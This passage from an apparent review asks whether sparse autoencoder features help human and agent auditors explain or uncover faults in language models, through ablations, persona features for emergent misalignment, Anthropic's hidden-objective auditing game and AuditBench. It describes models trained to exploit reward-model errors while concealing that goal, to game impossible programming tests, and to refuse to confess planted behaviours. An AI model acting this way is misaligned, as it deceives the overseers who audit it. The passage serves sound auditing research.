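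Ablating the feature lowered the model's accuracy on the 45 sentences from 6.7 to 4.4 percent (from three correct answers to two) instead of restoring it. A classifier trained on all 768 raw activations predicted failure as well as one trained on the 100 features that differed most (an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.927), so the SAE was not needed to predict the failures. The comparison does not show what caused them.

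Finally, the researchers repeated the analysis with five random seeds, and the feature ranked first with only one of them. The seeds generated new sets of 300 prompts, while GPT-2 and the SAE stayed the same, whereas Paulo and Belrose trained new SAEs. The result weakens the finding only to a limited extent, because the top features were nearly tied. The three that ranked first with the other seeds had ranked second, third and fifth on the original prompts, with values of d between 2.78 and 2.90. Most of the features in this group probably respond to "keys" as well. The failure rate was stable, at 75 to 93 percent of the "keys" sentences with every seed.

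These near-ties also limit what the ablation shows. It rules out the simple explanation that this one feature causes the failures, but several similar features were still active. Ablating the whole group would have been a better test.

The failures may also have a simpler explanation. An answer counted as correct only if its first word was the right name, but "gave the keys to" can naturally continue as "gave the keys to the car". If GPT-2 often wrote "the", it was continuing a common phrase, not confusing two people. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi released the model's answers, so anyone can check this. An auditor should read the outputs before looking for a cause inside the model.

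### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues had already reported a case in which ablation worked. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn either profession or gender. When they tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, its answers matched the person's gender far more often than their profession.

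To correct this, they estimated which features affected the classifier's answers and found 67 with large effects. For each feature, they read the examples that activate it and the tokens it promotes, and they judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some of these 55 promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. They then ablated all 55.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
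|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Chance on this test is 50 percent, so the match with gender fell from 37.4 points above chance to 4.0, a reduction of 89 percent. Accuracy on professions rose, so the ablation had not simply damaged the classifier. Removing the same number of neurons had much less effect, even though the researchers used the balanced data to help choose the neurons and had not used it to choose the features.

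This is strong evidence that the features carried the gender information the classifier used. But the case was easy, because the model was very small, there were only two professions and the researchers had built in the bias at full strength. In a harder setting, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) found that SAE features revealed associations between race and stigmatising concepts in clinical notes. When the model predicted a patient's risk from the notes, intervening on such features did not reliably reduce its racial bias.

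### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The best-known positive result on a large model comes from OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment happens when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it malicious in general. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for the cause.

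Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most. They steered the original model with each of these at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of the 40, they looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10 percent of the answers were incoherent, and ten features remained. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without scruples. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and steering in the opposite direction suppressed such answers in the misaligned models.

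A keyword search for "bad advice" or "insecure code" would not have found this feature, because its activating texts concern neither. Most of the other nine features have descriptions about sarcasm or fiction. The features also differ in their effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors.

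The evidence covers most of the claims in the table above. The feature's activation rose in every misaligned model in the main comparison, whichever field the bad advice came from, and perfectly separated those models from the aligned ones. The researchers steered a thousand features, so they could compare this feature's effect with many others, and their limit on incoherence rules out the explanation that steering simply broke down the text. But they used the same 44 prompts to choose the ten features and to measure the main effect, so the measured effect is probably somewhat exaggerated.

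Unlike ablation, steering in the opposite direction subtracts a fixed amount of the feature's direction at every token, even where the feature is inactive, so it can push the model past normal behaviour. It shows that the direction can control misalignment, but not how much of the misalignment comes from the feature's ordinary activity. Another experiment partly addresses this. Strengthening the feature in the original model improved its predictions of the bad-advice training data, so fine-tuning on that data should tend to strengthen the feature.

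The feature's activation also changed before the models' behaviour did. It rose substantially when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers on the test prompts. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature could therefore serve as an early warning, but its activation does not prove that a model is already misbehaving.

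*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results in four open models. Steering with single features made as many as 62 percent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models' rates of misaligned answers almost back to their original levels. The paper also found that fine-tuning weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. A search that ranks features only by how much their activation rises, as Wang and colleagues' did, can't find these weakened features.

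Wang and colleagues call their own case relatively straightforward. They already knew the behaviour and had prompts that brought it out and a model that could grade it. The model they studied was compared before and after a short round of training.

### Hiring bias, removed without SAE features

Karvonen and Marks measured hiring bias and also removed most of it by changing the model's activations, using concept directions instead of SAE features. To get a direction for gender, they averaged the model's activations on texts about men and on texts about women and took the difference, after adjusting for how much each activation normally varies. They did the same for race. The texts came from a synthetic dataset separate from the CVs used in the test.

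They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction, with length one, and $c$ is the midpoint, the new activations are

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u} - c)\,\mathbf{u}.$$

If men's texts average 4 along the direction and women's average 2, then $c$ is 3, and the edit moves an application from 2.2 to 3. The edit was applied to every token in every layer.

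The bias fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the model could infer race only from a college affiliation in the CV. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Setting the component along the direction to zero, instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, so the choice of replacement value can determine whether an experiment works.

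Editing along directions derived from unrelated texts removed the bias on real CVs, which is good evidence that the models' hiring decisions used the information along those directions. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to equally large edits along random directions, which the main results don't include. The result sets a baseline that SAE features would have to beat, but it isn't evidence about any SAE feature.

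### What an agent can do alone

In all these studies, people designed the tests and chose what to compare. An agent could do most of the steps well. It can write the matched applications, run the target model on them and calculate the gap. It can then rank the features, ablate the best candidates, draw comparison sets and run a standard benchmark to look for damage. Each step gives a number that the auditor can recompute. An agent can also read the answers, and doing so might have explained the "keys" failures early on.

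Between steps, an agent can choose the layer, the number of features, the names, the strength and the measure of bias, and it can keep trying combinations until one removes most of the gap. With enough attempts, eight features with no real influence will appear to shrink a 6-point bias. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent rewrote one description 45 times to raise its score, and an agent with an ablation tool has more settings to adjust.

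The auditor can prevent this by fixing a plan before the agent sees any results from the final test. For the hiring example, the plan could be:

- The agent chooses its features on one set of 1,000 pairs, and can experiment there as much as it likes.
- It names at most eight features, one layer and one kind of ablation before it gets a second set of 1,000 pairs, with new names and jobs.
- It runs the final test once, together with 100 comparison sets chosen by a fixed rule.
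- The claim succeeds if the candidates remove at least half of the bias and more than any comparison set, while the overall acceptance rate changes by less than 2 points.
- The agent reports the result whether or not the claim succeeds, along with everything it tried on the first set.

A plan can also include predictions, such as which further edits to an application will change the decision if the explanation is right.

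Some choices should not be left to the agent, even with a plan. Marks and colleagues had to judge whether each of 67 features was relevant to a person's profession. In hiring, the agent might find that a feature for career breaks lowers women's acceptance rate. Whether the firm may take career breaks into account is a legal and moral question that the agent cannot settle by ablating features.

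## Do features help agents uncover behaviour planted in a model?

Investigators can test a suspicion with a plan fixed in advance, but they may not have the right suspicion. To find out whether features help them form one, researchers need a model whose fault they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. The first team can then grade their reports. A tool's uplift is how much more often investigators succeed with it than without it.

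### A model trained to please its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the format as a game played on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted fault concerned reward models, which imitate human ratings to score a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot with information about these mistakes could learn to aim for a high score even when the answer is worse for the user.

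To create such a chatbot, the researchers first trained Haiku on invented articles, memos and paper abstracts about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, for example, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit the other five more often, though nobody had rewarded it for that. After it read a news article about a newly discovered error, it sometimes exploited that one too in its answer to an unrelated question. The model had therefore learned the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

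Three of the four teams of investigators received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. About 450 of the sample's 4.5 million texts were invented documents describing errors in reward models. To win, a team had to explain that the model behaved oddly because it was exploiting these errors, and list more than 90 percent of them. The decisive step was discovering that the model had learned about the invented errors, because a team could then find the rest by searching the data or asking the model.

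| Team | Access | Result | Hours until the discovery | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, training data, SAEs | won | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights, training data, SAEs | won | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | weights, training data, no SAEs | won | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | conversation with the model only | lost | – | more than 70 |

### How features figured in the wins

One researcher made Team 1's discovery by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." and reading through the features most active on the final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one for errors in reward models, and the texts that activated it most were the invented documents. The feature ranked much higher on the word "behaviors", so choosing that token instead would have saved most of the reading.

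Team 2 took a longer route. It first talked to the model and listed its strange habits. It then found a feature that was active when an answer suddenly changed subject, for instance to recommend a film. The team looked at features with similar directions, which led it to some training conversations that contained a hidden scratchpad, which the organisers had meant to remove. It used the scratchpad's label to get the model to reveal more of its habits. When the team put the habits it had found into a single prompt, the eighth most active feature was one for errors in reward models.

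Team 3 won without SAEs by using prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. The team began answers with a private note about what "I should remember not to mention". Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study of them, and the team planned to search the training data for both. Before doing so, the team happened to find an invented document by searching for an invented person's name, but it would almost certainly have found the documents anyway.

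The game doesn't show that SAEs made the search faster, even though Team 1 finished in 90 minutes. Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with SAEs, but they split it in two after one member solved the game before most of the others were awake. Team 1 consisted of that researcher and anyone who had seen the solution, and Team 2 was the rest of the group. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest individual result from a larger group. Team 2 was slower, and Team 3's time fell between theirs.

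A simpler method could also have replaced the SAE in Team 1's solution. Semantic search uses a small separate model to find texts close in meaning to a query. When the researchers later used Team 1's sentence as a query, the 20th closest text in the training data was an invented document. Semantic search doesn't use the internals of the model under investigation, so its success can't depend on anything that model has learned. The feature may likewise have responded only to the topic of AI behaviour.

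In other tests, SAEs found what semantic search missed. When asked what wedding rings are made of, the model added gold's atomic number because it believed that reward models favour such details. Semantic search usually failed on examples like this, where the conversation doesn't mention AI. But a feature for errors in reward models was the 18th most active of a million in this conversation. The same feature was active on 96 percent of the markers that open the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary conversations, which is much better evidence that the model's knowledge of the errors was linked to its behaviour.

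But the researchers who ran these tests already knew the answer. They also used an SAE they had trained after the game, because it had better features for these errors. Its training texts included the invented documents, so it had examples to learn those features from. An outside auditor with a ready-made SAE would have neither advantage.

### Anthropic's investigator agent

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced an investigator agent and had it play the same game. It could talk to the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

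In one published example, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the target recommends bottled water too often. It then questioned the target, which did recommend bottled water, so the claim about behaviour no longer depended on the SAE. But this behaviour was only one symptom of an underlying objective, which the agent still had to find.

A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions. A common problem was that it fixated on an early hypothesis. An agent that settles on "the model advertises products" after seeing the bottled water may spend the rest of its time collecting examples of advertising. Anthropic's researchers therefore ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent.

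If runs succeed independently 13 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1 - 0.87^n.$$

If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 43 percent for four runs and 75 percent for ten. If a pool of ten runs had a success rate of 42 percent, then either the runs tended to fail together or the outer agent didn't always recognise the right answer. Neither would be surprising, since the agents share the same habits and a confident wrong report can look as good as a correct one. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

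They found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. But features were not essential. Anthropic published the record of a winning run in which the agent's listed tools include several ways of talking to the model and two ways of searching the training data, but none for reading SAE features. At turn 30, the agent suspected a commercial bias from reward-model training. At turn 126, it searched the training data, found the invented Oxford study, and revised its explanation. It continued for another 650 turns and reported 139 behaviours, including promoting bottled water.

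The winning run's final report was in some ways worse than its earlier explanation. It concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that the target's training data contained coordinated fabrications about virtually every area of knowledge, from beekeeping to calligraphy. So winning this game doesn't mean that every conclusion in the report is correct.

### AuditBench's 56 models

Results from a single target model may depend on how its makers planted the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy.

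They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, similar to those in the earlier game. Each model then went through one of two kinds of training not to admit the behaviour. The milder kind used examples of answers that concealed it. The stronger kind, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalised answers that revealed it. With fourteen behaviours, each planted in two ways and hidden in two ways, there were 56 models.

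In an early version of the results, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before the training against confession, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9 percent. After the stronger training, both rates were around 1 or 2 percent. The researchers later found that mistakes in the data for this training had taught some models to write the user's reply after their own answer. They retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, so the latest figures differ slightly from these.

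The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always talk to the target, and in most settings it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name up to ten possible hidden behaviours. It succeeds if a language model judges any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. Naming one behaviour in ten guesses is much easier than the task in the original game, which required identifying the underlying cause and nearly all of its effects.

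### How the agent received its features

The SAE tool processes the same 50 prompts for every target. These are general questions about the model, such as "What is your goal?" At layer 50, the tool takes the 50 strongest features on each token of each prompt, together with their existing descriptions. The SAE is a ready-made one from Goodfire for the original Llama model.

This produces far too much text for an agent to read. *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, gives a sense of the problem. Even a short conversation can have thousands to millions of feature activations, according to Transformer Circuits Thread, and many concern only syntax or wording. The AuditBench tool therefore filters the list twice:

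1. Claude Haiku 4.5 removes features that it considers low-level or syntactic.
2. It rates, from 0 to 1, how well the remaining features on each token fit a common theme. The tool discards every token with a rating below 0.4.

The researchers chose 0.4 by trying different values on 12 of the targets. A lower threshold let in too much noise, and a higher one removed too many tokens. Any such filter can also discard the right clue. If a single feature for Russian foreign policy is active on a token where the other features have nothing in common, the second filter will probably remove it.

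The agent can't choose the prompts. Team 1 won by writing a sentence, reading the active features and trying another sentence, but the AuditBench tool returns a fixed list. If the agent sees a feature for computer programming, it can't check which features are active when the target solves an impossible programming problem, and can only go back to talking to the target.

### Features compared with other tools

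The default agent, which could only talk to the target, found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of its runs. The most successful tools either had the target write something other than an assistant's answer or supplied the first words of its answer. For example, user sampling has the target write the user's message, and text completion has it continue text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied starting points, and the tool returns all the results together.

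| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| SAE features | little benefit on any type of target |

The whole gain from the best tools comes from the scaffolding, because the same techniques did not help an agent that had to write its own starting points. Comparing features with the best tools therefore partly means comparing a fixed list with a tool that can generate a hundred new experiments at once.

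The gains also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On document-trained models, agents with scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs when the training against confession was milder and 82.6 percent when it was stronger. Their overall rate was 58.0 percent, so they must have averaged about 31 percent on conversation-trained models. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, agents with an extra tool often did worse than the default agent.

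The five tools that read or change activations had an average success rate of 46.9 percent on the easiest group, the document-trained models with the milder training, compared with 40.2 percent for the default agent. The best of the five were a form of steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. SAE features contributed little even in this group.

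The agent did best with tools that needed only the target's text. This result counts more against SAEs because the comparison seems to have favoured them. The training against confession used prompts and prefills, so it should have made the targets more resistant to questioning than to tools that read activations.

### Two behaviours, two results

Features did help with one behaviour. A target trained on documents expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The default agent rarely raised the subject. An agent with the SAE tool saw features described as "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", asked the target about AI policy, and noticed that the target was more critical of regulation for AI than for other fields.

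It is unclear how much the features helped. One version of *AuditBench* reports an increase from 0 to 3 successes in 16 runs, which could easily be due to chance, while the latest reports an increase from 1 to 8. In both versions, the agent did better with other tools. The version with the smaller increase reports 14 successes with activation oracles and 16 with scaffolded user sampling. The target model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned the SAE tool, so the result may not carry over to new models.

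In the second case, the features were relevant but the agent still failed. The target's task was to solve programming problems, some of them impossible. When given an impossible one, it wrote a program that returned the expected answers to the known tests and presented it as a complete solution. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked the target general questions about puzzles and code, but never gave it an impossible problem.

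The first behaviour follows almost directly from the feature descriptions, since an agent that reads "regulatory frameworks" has an obvious topic to ask the target about. A feature about programming formats is compatible with many hypotheses, such as that the target writes insecure code, prefers one programming language or refuses to use certain libraries. The agent could learn the right field from the feature, but it still needed an idea about what could be wrong in that field.

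Scaffolded user sampling worked so well on another behaviour, praising Anthropic researchers, because it supplied this missing detail. The target had learned the behaviour from conversations with those researchers, and when it wrote user messages itself, it often introduced the user as someone from Anthropic. The agent then compared the target's answers to different users and identified the behaviour in all 16 runs on the conversation-trained version. No tool that used activations helped with this behaviour.

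### From a tool's evidence to the agent's answer

Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model saw all of the tool's output at once and guessed the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

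Agents may use a good tool too little or badly. They typically tried user sampling 5 to 10 times and then returned to ordinary questions, even when their instructions told them to use it often. With prefilling, they often wrote an opening that the target would have produced anyway. These problems probably matter less for the SAE tool, because one call returns the whole list.

A noisy tool can also distract an agent from an approach that works. The Petri summaries are the clearest example. With them, the agent identified a target that agrees with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but its success on a target that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37, apparently because it relied on the summaries and explored less. Steering towards honesty did more harm, since steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. A long list of features contains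 similar false leads, and an agent that doesn't know what it is looking for has no easy way to rank the features.

The last cause is that evidence is hard to turn into a hypothesis. The judge already knows the behaviour and can easily see why a feature for programming formats is relevant, but the agent has to infer the behaviour from the feature. A test in which the judge knows the behaviour will therefore overestimate how much a tool helps an agent that doesn't.

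Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve, and in *SAEScientist-Bench*, agents with greater general capability also did better. AuditBench's SAE result comes from one small agent and one way of presenting features, so it doesn't show how much a stronger agent could do with the same SAE.

### Why did the two studies reach different results?

Anthropic's researchers found interpretability tools key to winning the original game, but SAE features added little in AuditBench. These results don't contradict each other, because the two games differ in many ways.

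| | Original game | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Target | one model with 52 related behaviours | 56 models with one behaviour each |
| SAE | trained on data that included the invented documents | ready-made, for the original Llama |
| Prompts on which to read features | the human teams' own | 50 fixed prompts |
| Training data | available to teams 1 to 3 and to the agent | not available |
| Investigator | human teams, later an Anthropic agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

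Access to the training data is probably the most important difference. In the original game, investigators used a feature to find the texts that activated it, and those texts described the model's objective in plain English, so Teams 1 and 2 hardly had to interpret the feature. An AuditBench agent gets only a short description and has to work out the behaviour by questioning the target. The comparison between human teams can't show how much this matters, because Team 4 had neither the data nor the weights.

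The SAEs differ almost as much. Goodfire's SAE learned its features from the original Llama, so it has no feature for anything that only the fine-tuned model represents. It can show that the target represents AI regulation, which the original model also represented, but perhaps not that the target opposes it. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, which studies another model with a planted behaviour, lists the same mismatch among its limitations. Jiang and colleagues also found no descriptions for some features in Goodfire's SAE, and an auditor may need some of those features.

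The alternatives to SAE features also differed. In the original game, semantic search could have replaced the SAE in Team 1's solution. AuditBench's agent had no data to search, but it had scaffolded tools that made the target produce text resembling its training data. In both cases, a method that did not use the target's activations did as well as features or better, so the findings are more consistent than the headline results suggest.

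Researchers could find out which difference matters by changing one at a time. For example, they could let the AuditBench agent choose its own prompts for the SAE tool, or train an SAE on each target. If they used the same 56 models, they could compare their results directly with the published ones.

### Does narrow fine-tuning leave unusually readable traces?

Both studies planted behaviour by training a model on a large amount of text about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such training makes the behaviour easier to find. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, the study compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and simple interpretability techniques revealed what text some of these models had been trained on. An agent that could see this comparison was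 much better at inferring what the fine-tuning was about than agents that could only prompt the model.

The targets' outputs also contain such traces. When Marks and colleagues had their model generate text from an empty prompt, 12 of 500 samples mentioned the invented errors of reward models. Few real faults would appear so readily, since most of what a model learns in ordinary training doesn't come from thousands of documents that describe it explicitly. Such documents probably also explain why text completion had very high success rates on AuditBench's document-trained models.

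Readable traces therefore inflate the results of several kinds of tool, including those that never use activations. They also make the SAE tool's poor result harder to excuse, because the targets should have been relatively easy to read. But the tool didn't take full advantage of the traces, because it ranked features by their activity in the target without subtracting their activity in the original Llama. Many of the strongest features would be equally strong in both models, and subtraction could have removed them.

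Such a comparison needs a version of the model from before the fault appeared, which an auditor may not have. Behaviour that arises in ordinary training may also leave more diffuse traces than planted behaviour. Early evidence on tools that read activations is not encouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that these tools did not improve agents' predictions of how prompt edits would affect behaviour that nobody had planted.

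## Do features help agents explain behaviour that nobody planted?

Unlike the organisers of an auditing game, people who see a model do something odd in ordinary use don't know the true cause in advance, so they can't check an explanation directly. Karvonen and colleagues instead judge an explanation by how well it helps someone predict what the target model will do when the prompt changes. For example, if a model makes a coding error because two variables have misleading names, renaming them should remove the error. This standard treats an explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour rather than its internal computation, so anyone who can run the model can test it.

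To apply the standard, they needed many unexplained behaviours and a set of experiments on each. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in which an agent edits prompts to look for the causes of odd behaviour.

### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses from the target model to each of 4,714 prompts. About nine in ten prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rest involve tools or special instructions to the model.
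2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags behaviour that is unexpected and appears in at least 30 percent of them. For each behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question that settles whether a response shows it.
3. An agent running on the same model looks for the cause with 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the same yes-or-no question about every response.
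4. Opus rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, on a scale from 1 to 10. CHIVE keeps investigations that average at least 8 over five ratings.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first two operations give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

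Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims that an agent can judge. Each claim is that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out results in between because, with 30 responses per prompt, chance alone can easily move a measured difference by 10 points or more. The table applies these rules to some of the `randomNum` experiments.

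| Edit to the prompt | Error rate (87% without edits) | Change | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% | 83 points | true |
| Rename them `range` and `offset` | 20% | 67 points | true |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | 43 points | left out |
| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% | 30 points | left out |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | 13 points | false |
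| Remove the code around the function | 93% | 7 points | false |

The false claims are plausible, because the agent thought each of these edits was worth testing. Someone guessing from common sense might well expect an explanatory comment to correct the error.

The agent concluded that the names `max` and `min` together make Gemma expect a range with those limits. The experiments support this well. But the agent was careless to list as refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful, because asking Gemma to find bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong, so they grade predictions only against the measured changes.

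They took up to two true and two false claims from each investigation. They then removed claims with a vague mechanism, with edits that changed several things at once, or with results that a second attempt failed to reproduce. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims, just over half of them true.

### Predicting with and without features

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims. It received the transcript (the prompt and the target's response), a definition of the behaviour, how often the behaviour occurred, and a description of the edit, and it gave the probability that the claim was true. One version of the agent received only this information. This transcript-only baseline is necessary because a capable model can often guess a cause by reading the transcript, as when Opus sees that `max` is a misleading name for a number that isn't the maximum.

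Another version could also consult an SAE up to five times per claim. Each time, it chose up to 32 tokens in the transcript and received the 15 most active features on each, with their descriptions from Neuronpedia. It could read up to 2,400 feature descriptions before answering. Unlike the AuditBench agent, it could choose which tokens to inspect. For `randomNum`, it could look at the parameter names and at the words in which Gemma gave the wrong range.

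Two further versions had other tools for reading activations. One had an activation oracle, and the other had a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this newer method as a response to a weakness of SAEs and similar tools, which is that their outputs "don't speak for themselves".

Karvonen and colleagues scored the agents by AUROC, which here is the probability that an agent rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. They repeated the test with agents from OpenAI and Google, partly in case Opus had an advantage on claims that came from another version of Opus.

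| What the agent could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool improved any agent's score. The SAE made almost no difference to Opus and GPT-5.5, and it made Gemini clearly worse.

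The effect on accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, follows from how often the features changed Opus's mind. Without tools, Opus was right about 73 percent of the true claims and 74 percent of the false ones. Consulting the SAE changed its answer on 13 percent of the true claims, and 76 percent of those changes were towards "the edit has no effect", which is the wrong answer for a true claim. The effect on accuracy for true claims was therefore

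$$13 \times (0.24 - 0.76) \approx -7 \text{ points}.$$

On false claims, 8 percent of answers changed, and 71 percent of those changes were towards "no effect", the correct answer, so accuracy on these claims rose by about 3 points. Overall accuracy, however, fell from about 73.5 to 71.5 percent. AUROC hardly changed because it depends only on how the agent ranks the claims. The features mostly made Opus more doubtful that any edit would matter, without making it better at telling which ones would.

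### Could a better set-up have helped?

The negative result held under many variations. On a second target model, Qwen3-8B, no tool beat the transcript either. With 2 or 10 consultations instead of 5, or 16 or 64 tokens instead of 32, the SAE's effect on AUROC stayed between −0.005 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Karvonen and colleagues rewrote the agents' instructions by hand and had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the instructions and settings for each tool overnight, but neither improved the results. They got the same result on the full set of 4,433 claims and when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering.

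Another experiment suggests that the transcript-only agent, Opus, did not predict as much as possible without running the experiments being predicted, though nobody knows how high that limit is. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on the results of thousands of CHIVE experiments on their own behaviour. On unfiltered claims from new investigations, the trained models scored slightly higher than Opus reading the same transcripts, by 0.015 and 0.033 respectively.

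The trained models don't seem to have learned to predict behaviour by reading their own internal states. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The training probably taught both models which sorts of edits tend to affect Qwen.

### The missing link between cue and behaviour

A claim links a cue in the prompt, such as the parameter names, to a behaviour, such as the wrong range. The tools' outputs almost always contained both but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues measured this for the natural-language autoencoder, whose outputs are the easiest to read. For 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, they had a language model check the outputs, and it found an explicit causal statement for only 3 (0.6 percent). Checking every token of the transcript instead of only those the agent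 had chosen raised this to just 1.2 percent.

The researchers didn't count such statements for SAE features, but features can hardly do better, because their descriptions come from other texts. Even if descriptions such as "names of function parameters" and "numerical ranges" were correct, the agent couldn't tell from them whether the names caused the error in this conversation.

Weaker hints were common but didn't help much in telling true claims from false ones. A second judge found at least one output supporting the proposed cause for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. Used alone, the frequency of these hints predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only agent on the same claims. Adding them to that agent's predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

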